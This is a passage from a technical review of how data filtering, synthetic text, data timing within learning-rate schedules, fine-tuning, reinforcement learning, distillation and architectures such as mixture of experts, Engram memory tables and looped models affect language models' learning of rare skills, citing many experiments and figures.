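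Scale still matters most among the best models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using a regression to split differences in MMLU-Pro scores among training compute, release date, developer and a remainder specific to each model. Improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 7.5 over the period, or by roughly 3.5 a year. The compute used to train the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold. By their formula, the shared improvements alone would raise a score from 50% to 67%, while the extra compute alone would raise it from 50% to 95%. They attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

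Efficiency mattered much more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold. The most efficient developer, Microsoft, got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and its Phi models are known for relying on synthetic text. But the regression cannot separate the effect of data from that of a developer's other methods. It also counts additional tokens as compute, so its efficiency estimates include gains from better text but not from more text.

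### Which terms of the scaling law change?

Better data might simply act like more data. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, express this idea by adding a quality score, Q, to the scaling law:

L(N, D, Q) = L0 + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

Q is 1 for clean data and 0.5 if half the documents are corrupted. To measure its effect, the researchers replaced half of the tokens with random ones in up to half of the documents in a web dataset, then trained small language models on 100 million to 10 billion tokens. Both β and γ were about 0.40.

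The formula implies an effective dataset size of D × Q^(γ/β). Here γ/β is almost exactly 1, so effective size falls about as fast as quality, and corrupting half of the documents did about as much harm as deleting them. The paper concludes that effective size falls more slowly than quality because γ is less than 1, but this depends on the ratio γ/β, not on γ alone. In a similar experiment on translation the ratio was 0.69, so the damaged sentences kept some of their value.

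In this formula, using better text or more text leaves the size term, A/N^α, unchanged. However, Subramanyam and colleagues used only one model size for each task, so they could not have detected a change in how loss depends on size.

Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on 23 versions of Common Crawl. Curation changed every term of the scaling law. In one series of datasets, removing offensive pages raised the exponent for model size from 0.26 to 0.44, and further cleaning and deduplication lowered it to 0.34. The exponent for data fell from 0.23 to 0.16. Higher exponents usually came with higher coefficients, which cancelled part of the benefit. As a result, the curves for different datasets cross, and the best dataset for a small model can be worse than other datasets for a large one.

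The size of these effects is doubtful. The researchers report that removing exact copies made training 100 times more efficient, but they read this figure from curves extrapolated far beyond their largest models. The fit for the deduplicated data also implies that unlimited scale would reduce the loss to 0.05, which would make human writing almost perfectly predictable.

Their comparison of filters is more relevant to rare tasks. They tested each model on about 20 kinds of text, including emails, court opinions and medical papers. When they ranked 14 filtered datasets by the fitted terms, the rankings for different kinds of text agreed only moderately, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.46. A single value of Q could not describe these datasets, because their quality depends on what the model is supposed to learn.

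### What quality filters keep and discard

In the September 2026 experiment, models trained on the Pile scored much worse than models trained on OpenWebText, even though the Pile combines 22 sources, such as medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, and OpenWebText is far narrower. The researchers' explanation is that patents and parliamentary debates do little to help a model answer the ordinary English questions in the tests. They expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales because OpenWebText is so small. A model trained on the Pile may well have learned things about patents that none of the ten tests could measure, and a developer who relied on those tests would discard the patents. The result can't show how often tests miss such knowledge, since the two datasets differ in many other ways.

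In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) directly measured how filters affect particular kinds of text. They sorted 200 billion tokens of web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, then applied two widely used filters. The FineWeb-Edu filter selects for educational value, and the DCLM filter selects text that resembles chatbot answers and Reddit explanations.

| Category | Share before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
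|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Industry | 1.7% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Technical documentation | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Legal notices | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Some small categories grew and others shrank. If the relationship between data frequency and model size that Gu and colleagues measured on invented biographies held here, a model would have to be about four times larger to make up for the fivefold drop in text about games. The increase in science text would help as much as making the model about three times larger. These categories are much broader than a rare task, so a filter could remove a whole subject without changing the shares in the table.

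Both filters raised the average benchmark score of a 1B model, from 51.6% to 54.2% and 55.1%. Both also made the model worse at predicting unfiltered web text, raising the loss by 0.20 and 0.15. Getting worse at predicting advertisements does no harm, but the model also got worse at some useful things. The FineWeb-Edu filter halved the share of text about home and hobbies, and the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday activities, fell from 57.5% to 56.0%. Because this test revealed the gap, Wettig and colleagues could correct it. They kept the filter but rebalanced the topics and formats, and the score rose to 62.5%.

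*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* selected web pages that resembled the questions in chosen benchmarks and trained models with 7 billion parameters on them. The model trained on pages matched to HellaSwag answered 15.6% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly, compared with 48.8% for the model trained on pages matched to TriviaQA. Matching the data to ten standard benchmarks gave the best average on those ten, but the resulting model scored 44.2% on 39 other tests, below the 46.3% from data selected with the ordinary DCLM filter.

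Selection also helped some abilities much more than others. Compared with no filtering, it cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 10.4 on simple science questions but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The researchers suggest that selection works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents. If so, a rare skill that appears in scattered sentences on ordinary pages would be among the hardest to improve through selection.

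Filters keep some unusual material. The filter in *CuraWeb* (2026) discarded about a quarter of the remaining documents, cutting heavily from adult content, games and online communities, but it barely touched the small categories of religion and clothing. The DCLM filter nearly tripled the share of technical documentation in Wettig and colleagues' data, yet *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) finds that it selects too little code, and that adding a varied selection of code gave the best overall results.

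The choice of reference collection also biases what a filter keeps. *AboutMe* (2024) finds that classifiers trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia favour news and media sites. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that classifiers can remove good writing in dialect or colloquial language. A filter can also only select from text that exists. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that the Romanian web contains a much smaller share of science and maths text than the English web, although filtering still improved the Romanian model.

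### Larger models need less filtering

The benchmark-matching experiments also tested how much text to keep. With 10^20 operations, models did best on the top 3% of the data, and with 10^23 the best share was projected to be 30%. The fitted formula is:

best percentage to keep = 4 × 10^-5 × C^0.25

C is the training compute. The formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is less than the largest training runs use. That is a long extrapolation, and the starting data had already been through basic cleaning.

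In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of different sizes on 670 million tokens of almost raw web text from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered text. They even benefited from extra pages with their words in random order.

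Their explanation, that a large network can keep poor text from affecting the components it uses for good text, resembles Huang and colleagues' account of interference. The comparison favours unfiltered text, though, because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which the models had to repeat many times. Real filtered datasets contain trillions of tokens. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat using a standard filter only at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite.

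These papers measured average loss on general text, so they don't show that large models learn the rare tasks in the discarded pages. But a model can't learn from pages that are left out of its training data. Strict filtering helps small models most, but it is also most likely to remove tasks that nobody thought to test. Larger models benefit less from it, so their developers can keep more of those pages.

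### Can synthetic text supply what is missing?

A model that writes documents freely will seldom write about rare subjects. If it writes about a subject in one of every million documents on average, there is a 37% chance that a set of a million documents will contain nothing on it. Ardalani and colleagues describe this as cutting off the tail of the distribution, although their measurements did not always fit that description.

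Rewritten pages stay tied to the subjects of the originals but are less varied. *Recycling the Web* (2025) counted the distinct pairs of neighbouring words in samples of text and found more in raw pages than in any kind of rewritten text. The rewritten pages still differed enough from filtered web pages that combining the two could widen coverage. *DataOrchestra* (2026) supports combining them, since two rewriting methods did poorly when models trained only on their output but beat raw text when half of the tokens came from high-scoring original pages.

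More rewrites eventually stop helping. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that the benefit of varying the instructions to the rewriting model levels off at about 20 billion tokens. *BeyondWeb* (2025) finds that variety becomes critical as synthetic data approaches a trillion tokens.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) looked at why the returns diminish. Methods such as Active Reading, which Lin and colleagues used on Wikipedia, produced documents that varied in style but often covered very similar topics. The researchers then had the rewriting model write each document to help answer a specific question. Accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, even when they outnumbered the original tokens by more than 100 to 1. Synthetic data can therefore include details that ordinary paraphrases skip, as long as the source contains them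 and a person or another model asks about them.

Rare subjects often lack good source text. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese text, found that rewriting good pages raised a 7B model's score by 3.4 points, while rewriting poor ones raised it by only 0.5. Scores on general knowledge sometimes fell slightly, possibly because the rewriting model had distorted facts. If a subject has only a few badly written pages, rewriting may add little, and a model that barely knows the subject cannot be trusted to fill the gaps. The problem is smaller for tasks whose answers a computer can calculate. For example, a short program can write any number of correct examples of the slope problems Gu and colleagues used, without any source pages.

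## Does it matter when in training the model meets the rare data?

After choosing the training data, a developer still has to decide when the model sees each part. Any gain from changing the timing requires no extra data and almost no extra computation. Timing matters because of two opposing effects. A model forgets some of what it learns, and Huang and colleagues found that small models forget rare tasks especially quickly when long gaps separate the examples. The model has less time to forget data it sees late in training, which is a reason to show rare data then. But developers usually make the updates smaller towards the end, so late data changes the model less.

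### How the learning rate rises and falls

The learning rate sets the size of each update. Developers raise it from near zero over the first few thousand updates, because large changes to an untrained network can make training unstable. A high rate then lets the model improve quickly, but each update contains random error because every batch is only a small sample of the data. Lowering the rate near the end lets these errors average out, and the loss drops sharply.

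A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually over nearly the whole run, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps it high for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes training a small model of European languages on a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The learning rate rose to 0.0025 over 6,000 updates, later dropped to 0.0005, and fell to zero over the final 10% of training, when high-quality text made up 30% of the data.

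Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, explain why the final model retains some batches better than others. AdamW, the usual method for updating language models, also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which prevents the parameters from growing too large. The final parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates, and update i has the weight

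c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1} λ) × (1 − η_{i+2} λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

Here η_i is the learning rate at update i, λ is the strength of the shrinkage and T is the total number of updates. The first factor is small if the learning rate was low when the model saw the batch. The other factors reduce the weight slightly with each later update. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and a λ of 0.1, about 61% of an update's effect remains after 10,000 further updates and less than 1% after 95,000. Early training still matters because later updates build on it, but a fact that appeared only in an early batch has little effect on the final model.

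To measure retention directly, Bergsma and colleagues tested finished models on their own training batches. Loss was lowest on batches from late in training, but higher on the very last ones, when the learning rate was close to zero. The researchers then trained a 610M-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of them from a mixture rich in computer code. They did this ten times, placing the code mixture in a different tenth of training each time. On all three learning-rate schedules they tried, the model did best on code when the mixture appeared where retention was strongest. One schedule cut the rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run, and the best place for the code was before that drop.

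This may explain a puzzling result from Meta's Llama 3. Adding maths problems at the end of training greatly improved the 8B model's score on similar problems but did nothing for the 405B model. The larger model's final phase lasted 40 million tokens, in batches of 16 million, so it had only about three updates, at a learning rate already close to zero. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that the model would have retained almost nothing from them. But they did not retrain the 405B model to test this explanation, and it may also have had less to gain.

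### Putting scarce data in a mid-training phase

Mid-training is a late phase of pretraining that uses a smaller, more targeted mix of data, often rich in maths, code or other valuable text. The model retains more from this part of training, and the scarce data can make up a large share of every batch. Two billion tokens of maths spread through 220 billion tokens of training would make up less than 1% of each batch, but at the end they could fill every batch for a thousand updates. Topics below the threshold frequency measured by Gu and colleagues might then rise above it for a while, and training would finish before the model forgot them.

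*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) tested when the scarce data should arrive and when the learning rate should fall. The researchers first trained a 630M-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then continued for another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% came from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Within each group of runs, they kept the amount of maths and the total computation the same and varied only how the maths was spread out and when the learning rate fell. They made more than 250 runs, including similar tests on a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters.

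When the learning rate fell throughout the 21 billion tokens, starting the maths earlier and mixing it with web text worked better than saving it for the end. When maths made up 10% of the tokens, the loss on new maths text was 1.679 if all the maths came at the end and 1.611 if it was spread over the second half, at 20% of each batch. Judging by the settings, the learning rate averaged about 7% of its peak during the last tenth of this period and 27% during the second half, so the earlier maths produced much larger updates.

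When the learning rate stayed constant, the order of the results reversed, and putting all the maths at the end worked best. The table compares the loss on maths for four schedules. The first column shows the best mixture of maths and web text that the researchers tested with a learning rate that fell throughout. The other columns show schedules with maths alone at the end. The loss before any of this training was 2.147.

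| Maths tokens | Rate falls throughout | Rate stays constant | Rate falls from the start of the maths | Rate falls over the last 40% of the maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 billion | 1.611 | 1.542 | 1.539 | 1.516 |
| 5.2 billion | 1.502 | 1.472 | 1.448 | 1.428 |
| 10.0 billion | 1.419 | 1.422 | 1.383 | 1.369 |

The best schedule kept the learning rate high when the maths began and lowered it only near the end. With 5.2 billion maths tokens, it came close to the loss that a steadily falling rate reached with 10 billion, so better timing reduced the loss almost as much as doubling the data. The differences are far larger than chance variation, which was at most 0.0023 across repeated runs of the 630M model. In all 19 sets of runs that tested when to lower the rate, it worked best to do so over the last 10 to 40% of the period containing the special data. The same was true for the mixture-of-experts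 model and when Python code replaced the maths.

The researchers explain the reversal with a simplified mathematical model in which maths text has some features that web text does not train. The remaining error on such a feature shrinks as e^(−2sR), where s is the feature's importance and R is the sum of the learning rates over all the maths updates. If the learning rate is constant, R is the same wherever the maths appears, so the timing affects only the random error, which is lowest when training ends with maths alone. If the rate is falling, moving some maths earlier increases R, and this can outweigh the extra random error.

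Other experiments also found that the benefit of adding data late depends on the learning rate schedule. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules on a 0.1B model, with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. The curated data gave the best result with warmup-stable-decay but slightly lowered the score with cosine, probably because the learning rate was already too low for the model to adapt. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, tested much scarcer data. They trained a 150M model with 4 million tokens of maths, or 0.1% of its training data, placed at the end. Lowering the learning rate over the last tenth of training instead of the whole run had the same effect as having 28 times as much maths.

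These gains are large, but they are reductions in average loss, which barely reflects how well a model handles the rarest methods in a domain. None of these experiments compared better timing with a larger model. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, lower loss on maths usually came with higher loss on web text.

### Should some of the scarce data come earlier?

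Saving all the scarce data for the end of training is often not the best plan. Kotha and Liang searched for better ways to divide their 4 million tokens of target data between the main part of training and a final phase. Mixing general web text into the final phase, a technique called replay, improved performance on the target data even though that text was less relevant. Replay had the same effect as increasing the target data by up to 2.06 times. Also moving some of the target data earlier raised the best gain to 4.8 times. When three-quarters of the target data was in the main part of training, replay no longer helped.

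The amount of scarce data affects the best time to introduce it. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, a 1B-parameter model learned most from a 300-million-token music dataset when the music appeared from the start. With 30 million tokens of music, it did better when the music made up 1% of the last 20 billion training tokens. This late phase and an early mixture with 0.1% music each used 200 million tokens of music, about seven passes through the dataset, so the difference between the two runs comes from timing. With 3 million tokens, the late phase repeated the music about 67 times and the model overfitted.

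A late start also limits how much special data the model can absorb at once. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) varied the start of mid-training from 12 billion to 105 billion tokens and the share of special data from 10% to 80%. For code, starting early with 80% code worked best. With a late start, a share that high did harm, and a smaller one worked better.

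### Null results on ordering

There is only weak evidence that it helps to teach a model like a student, with easy material before hard or one skill before another. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 761 fine-tuning runs on 12 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using competition problems from subjects such as algebra and geometry. It compares models trained on the same two subjects in opposite orders. The largest difference was 6.2 percentage points, but two repeats of that comparison gave 1.0 and −1.5 points.

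A developer who tries many orders and keeps the best one will tend to select a lucky run. Chen and colleagues calculate that the best order's apparent advantage grows with the number tried, even if order has no effect. Their tests could reliably detect only differences above about 5.4 points, so a smaller effect may exist. They also studied one broad domain with hundreds of examples per subject, so their results are weak evidence about a skill with only a few examples.

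Two pretraining studies also found that data order had small effects. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) presented the same selected data in three different orders, and the final loss changed by only about 0.004. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty. The models went through the same phases of learning with every order. Random order made training less stable in the smaller models, but this difference shrank with model size.

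Spacing has a clearer effect than order. Chen and colleagues found that mixing two subjects beat training on one after the other for all six pairs, by an average of 4.8 points on the two scores combined. About three-quarters of the gain came from the subject that would otherwise have come first, because the model forgot less of it. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) trained models with 59 million to 511 million parameters on repeated passes through a billion tokens. Repeating each chunk many times in a row was far worse than returning to it once per pass, while the order of the chunks within a pass hardly mattered. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding about gaps, since repeating a chunk in a row produces one burst of examples and then a long gap.

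### What fine-tuning adds and removes

Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of examples after pretraining, can strengthen a skill that was very rare in the original data. Basque, for instance, makes up about 0.035% of Common Crawl. Kotha and Liang trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque mixed with general text, which raised accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by 2% over training on Basque alone. In a similar test, adding general instructions to web navigation examples raised accuracy by up to 4.5%. The runs with extra text also took more updates, so these gains required more training.

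Fine-tuning works better if pretraining already included the same data. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, models with this early exposure also needed smaller changes during fine-tuning, so they lost less of their general ability. Models without it overfit more slowly when general text made up 10 or 20% of the fine-tuning data, but they still did not match the models that had it.

The learning rate during fine-tuning affects how much the model forgets. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained models with 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. Training at a lower rate preserved more English but took longer. When English text was mixed in, a high rate did not cause the extra forgetting.

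Replay can also target the examples that a model is losing. *When to Review* (2026) adapts an algorithm from flashcard software to schedule each example's next review according to how well the model predicts it. But *Replay on Demand* (2026) notes that replay can protect only what is in the replay data. If that data has no examples of a rare ability, the training program can't detect that the model is losing it. Developers who fine-tune another company's model often don't have the original training data. Substitute data still reduced forgetting in the *Replay on Demand* experiments, but it gave a less accurate measure of what the models had lost.

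### Why reinforcement learning needs some successes

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can use it without worked solutions, as long as they have a way to check the answers. But the model has to produce a good answer before training can reinforce it.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, use a method that makes this requirement easy to see. The model writes N answers to a problem. Wrong answers get no weight, and each correct answer gets a weight of 1 divided by the fraction that were correct. If the model solves the problem with probability p, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is

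1 − (1 − p)^N

With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 81% for a problem the model solves 10% of the time, and 15% for one it solves 1% of the time. If the success rate is 0.01%, only about one set of attempts in 600 contains a correct answer, and the others produce no update. A model that never succeeds learns nothing from the problem. Developers can get around this by starting with easier problems, giving credit for partial answers or showing the model some solutions first.

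Song and colleagues tested whether showing a model worked solutions earlier in training makes reinforcement learning more effective. They trained a 124M model on 20 billion tokens of text and on worked solutions to logic puzzles, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles that combined the same operations in new ways. In some runs, the model saw the solutions in a separate phase just before reinforcement learning. In others, the researchers mixed the solutions into the end of pretraining and kept showing them during reinforcement learning. The separate phase gave the higher score before reinforcement learning, but the best mixed runs scored higher after it, even on puzzles larger than any in training. A model's score just after it sees scarce data can therefore be a poor guide to how much that data will help later.

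### What reinforcement learning makes a model forget

In the same study, Song and colleagues measured forgetting in a 0.76B model that learned to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning. They mixed in web text, maths, code and reasoning examples, similar to their mid-training data, as 0 to 5% of the training tokens. For comparison, they trained another model on the extra text before reinforcement learning instead of during it.

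Every mixture that included the extra text improved the model's predictions of new text of the same kind, and larger shares helped more. The model that saw the text beforehand got worse at predicting such text during reinforcement learning. Mixing also generally improved accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions. Maths accuracy fell very slightly as the share of extra text rose, but at the largest shares the model was most likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts.

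The main drawback was that coding accuracy on a single attempt fell as the share of extra text increased. With the average share fixed at 0.5%, stopping the extra text halfway through training gave better coding accuracy than spreading it evenly. The model also kept its gains in science, but it lost some of its improvement at predicting the extra text.

The lower coding scores did not last either. When Song and colleagues then trained all the models on coding by reinforcement learning, every model that had received extra text during maths training finished with higher coding accuracy than the one that had not. The model with the 5% share did best. All of these models are small, and the tests covered common abilities, so the results may differ for rare abilities.

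Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget problems it has just learned to solve. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) added previously solved problems back into training. Results improved when these problems made up about 2% of the training examples. A 10% share worked less well than 4% because it left less room for new problems.

### New skills or hidden ones?

A model may score higher after reinforcement learning only because it uses a method it already had more reliably, not because it has gained a new skill. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time before training fails most single attempts, but it has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. Researchers therefore compare the original and trained models over many attempts at each problem.

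Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University made this comparison in 2025. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly brought out abilities the models already had and made some less common solutions harder to reach. A team at Nvidia got a different result the same year after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

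The two results are compatible if short training mainly makes known methods more reliable and longer training combines them into new ones. The test also can't prove that a skill was absent, because a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%, which is enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Neither study controlled how often the skills had appeared in pretraining, so the results don't show whether a small model can gain a skill it missed because the examples were too rare.

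Distillation does not need early successes. A large model, the teacher, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the student, trains on them. In another version, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Either way, the student can learn from a method it would never have found itself. The teacher can also write many examples of a rare task, so that the student sees it much more often.

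The Chinese company DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation in January 2025, using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 47% on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. When it was instead fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of DeepSeek's R1 model, it scored 72.6%. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike the reinforcement learning they tested, let models solve problems they couldn't solve before. In both cases, developers had deliberately trained for competition maths, so the gain might be smaller for a skill that was rare in the teacher's own training.

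R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the smaller model's improvement depended on DeepSeek having trained a model about 20 times as large. Once a large model has a skill, other developers can pass it on to many small ones at a much lower cost. But the teacher model must first learn the skill some other way, and a developer must think to ask for it.

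## Can a different architecture do the work of more parameters?

Every parameter takes up memory, and in a dense model each one also adds computation for every token. Some architectures add parameters that the model skips for most tokens, which reduces the computation needed to train and run a large model but not the memory needed to store it. Others try to get better results from the same number of parameters by running the same layers several times or by combining several small models.

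### Mixture of experts

In each layer of a transformer, attention combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and adds a small router that scores them for each token. The token passes only through the few experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs. Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model.

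In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at DeepSeek and Peking University trained a dense model with 4.1 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion on the same 262 billion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model sends each token through six of 72 experts, plus two that process every token. Both models have 3.8 billion active parameters, so training them took about the same compute. The mixture-of-experts model scored higher on MMLU's exam questions (57.4% vs. 48.6%) and on TriviaQA's trivia questions (48.8% vs. 33.0%).

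*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026), a study from Meta, found that a model with 0.3 billion active parameters could outperform a dense model with 1 billion at the same training compute. It needed at least eight experts for every one in use. The version with eight has 1.3 billion parameters in total, more than the dense model it beat, so the saving is in computation, not in parameter storage. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a mixture of experts can hold almost as many facts as a dense model with the same total parameters.

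The design is now standard in the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini, and Apple uses it in a model that runs on personal devices. Its main drawback is memory use. The router selects experts based on the model's internal state, so the experts a token will need at a given layer are unknown until the token reaches that layer. All the experts therefore usually have to be ready in the fast, expensive memory of the graphics processors (GPUs).

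### Engram and other memory layers

Engram, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in January 2026, adds parameters as a table that the model can look things up in. An ordinary model has to work out what a familiar phrase refers to every time it appears. In an earlier analysis that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented only the country Wales in its first few layers, and did not identify the person until the sixth. Engram can retrieve information about such a phrase in one step:

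1. The program merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalisation or a leading space. This reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. At each position, it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, such as "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
3. A hash function, a fixed calculation that always gives the same result for the same input, turns each sequence into a row number in a table. There are far more possible sequences than rows, so different sequences sometimes share one. Engram uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, because two sequences that collide in one table will rarely collide in all the others.
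4. The program joins the vectors (lists of numbers) from those rows into one. The numbers are parameters, and the model learns them during training.
5. A gate compares the retrieved vector with the model's internal state, which reflects the preceding text, and multiplies the vector's contribution by a number between 0 and 1. If the phrase's usual meaning doesn't fit the context, or a collision has returned something irrelevant, the gate can reduce the contribution to almost nothing.
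6. After a small amount of further processing, the model adds the result to its internal state and continues as usual.

The gate's value is σ(h·k/√d), where h is the internal state and k is a version of the retrieved vector, both rescaled to a standard size, and d is the number of entries in each. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate's value is high when h and k point in similar directions.

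The model looks up the same number of rows however large the table is, so enlarging the table adds almost no computation. Cheng and colleagues kept the total and active parameters constant and varied how they divided the inactive parameters between experts and the table. The model did best when the table got about 20 to 25% of them. In models with 9.9 billion parameters, this split lowered the loss from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109. When the table got about 60%, the model still did about as well as one with experts alone. Giving the table nearly all of them made the model worse, because a table cannot replace computation that depends on context.

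They then trained larger models. Engram-27B has 55 experts instead of 72 and uses the freed parameters for a table with 5.7 billion parameters. Engram-40B also has 55 experts, but its table has 18.5 billion parameters. Every model listed below has 3.8 billion active parameters.

| Test | Dense, 4.1B | Experts only, 26.7B | Engram, 26.7B | Engram, 39.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
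| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (often obscure facts) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

The gain on MMLU is 3.0 points. The 3.4 in the paper's summary is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test. Surprisingly, the table helped more with reasoning than with trivia. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the early layers no longer have to piece familiar phrases together, which leaves more layers for harder work. The internal state at layer 5 of Engram-27B most resembled the state at about layer 12 of the model without a table.

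The table stores much of the model's factual knowledge. When the researchers switched it off in a trained model, the TriviaQA score fell to 29% of its previous value, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93% of theirs. Some of the fall may reflect the disruption caused by removing a component that the model had always relied on.

Engram also avoids the memory problem that comes with experts. Its row numbers depend only on the input text, so the system can start fetching the vectors before the model uses them. Cheng and colleagues attached a table with 100 billion parameters to dense models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and kept the table in the computer's ordinary memory. The models generated text only 1.9% and 2.8% more slowly. At two bytes per parameter, such a table takes up 200 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of the GPU they used. This experiment measured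 only speed, and the largest table in the benchmark results has 18.5 billion parameters. In separate tests, loss fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as the table grew to about 13 billion parameters.

Engram is one of several designs known as memory layers. In others, such as product-key memory, the model's internal state selects which entries to read. This lets the memory respond to meaning as well as exact wording, but the system can't fetch the entries in advance. An earlier method, OverEncoding, also looks up short token sequences, but averages the results into the model's input without a gate. It gained much less than Engram did from a table of the same size.

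### Running the same layers several times

A looped model sends its internal state through the same layers more than once. Often only the middle layers repeat, with a few ordinary layers before and after them. Four passes through a group of four layers take about as much computation as 16 different layers, but need only a quarter of the parameters.

The best-known examples are the Ouro models from ByteDance and several universities. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The finished models run through all their layers up to four times. The 1.4B model scored 71.0% on BBH, the same as Alibaba's dense Qwen3 4B, and 78.9% on GSM8K, against 72.9% for Qwen3. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, it scored 67.4%, below Qwen3's 73.2%.

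The looped model needs less memory to store, but it doesn't need less computation to run. Four passes through its 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation per token as a dense model with 5.6 billion. The two models also learned from different data. Ouro's last phase of pretraining included a lot of maths, code and worked answers, which may explain some of its advantage on maths problems.

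Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained 116 models on the same web text, with the middle layers repeated one, two, four or eight times, and fitted a scaling law in which the parameter count is replaced by

effective parameters = parameters used once + r^φ × repeated parameters

Here r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, each pass would be worth as much as a new set of layers, and if it were 0, repeating the layers would add nothing. The measured value was 0.46, so four passes make the repeated layers worth about 1.9 times their size. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with 1 billion. A developer with enough memory for the 580 million parameter model would therefore do better to train that one.

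The value of φ depends on the design. Hyperconnections, which add channels for passing information between loops, raised it to 0.65. A common shortcut that skips part of the gradient calculation lowered it to 0.38, although the models' loss improved because the saved compute was used to train on more text.

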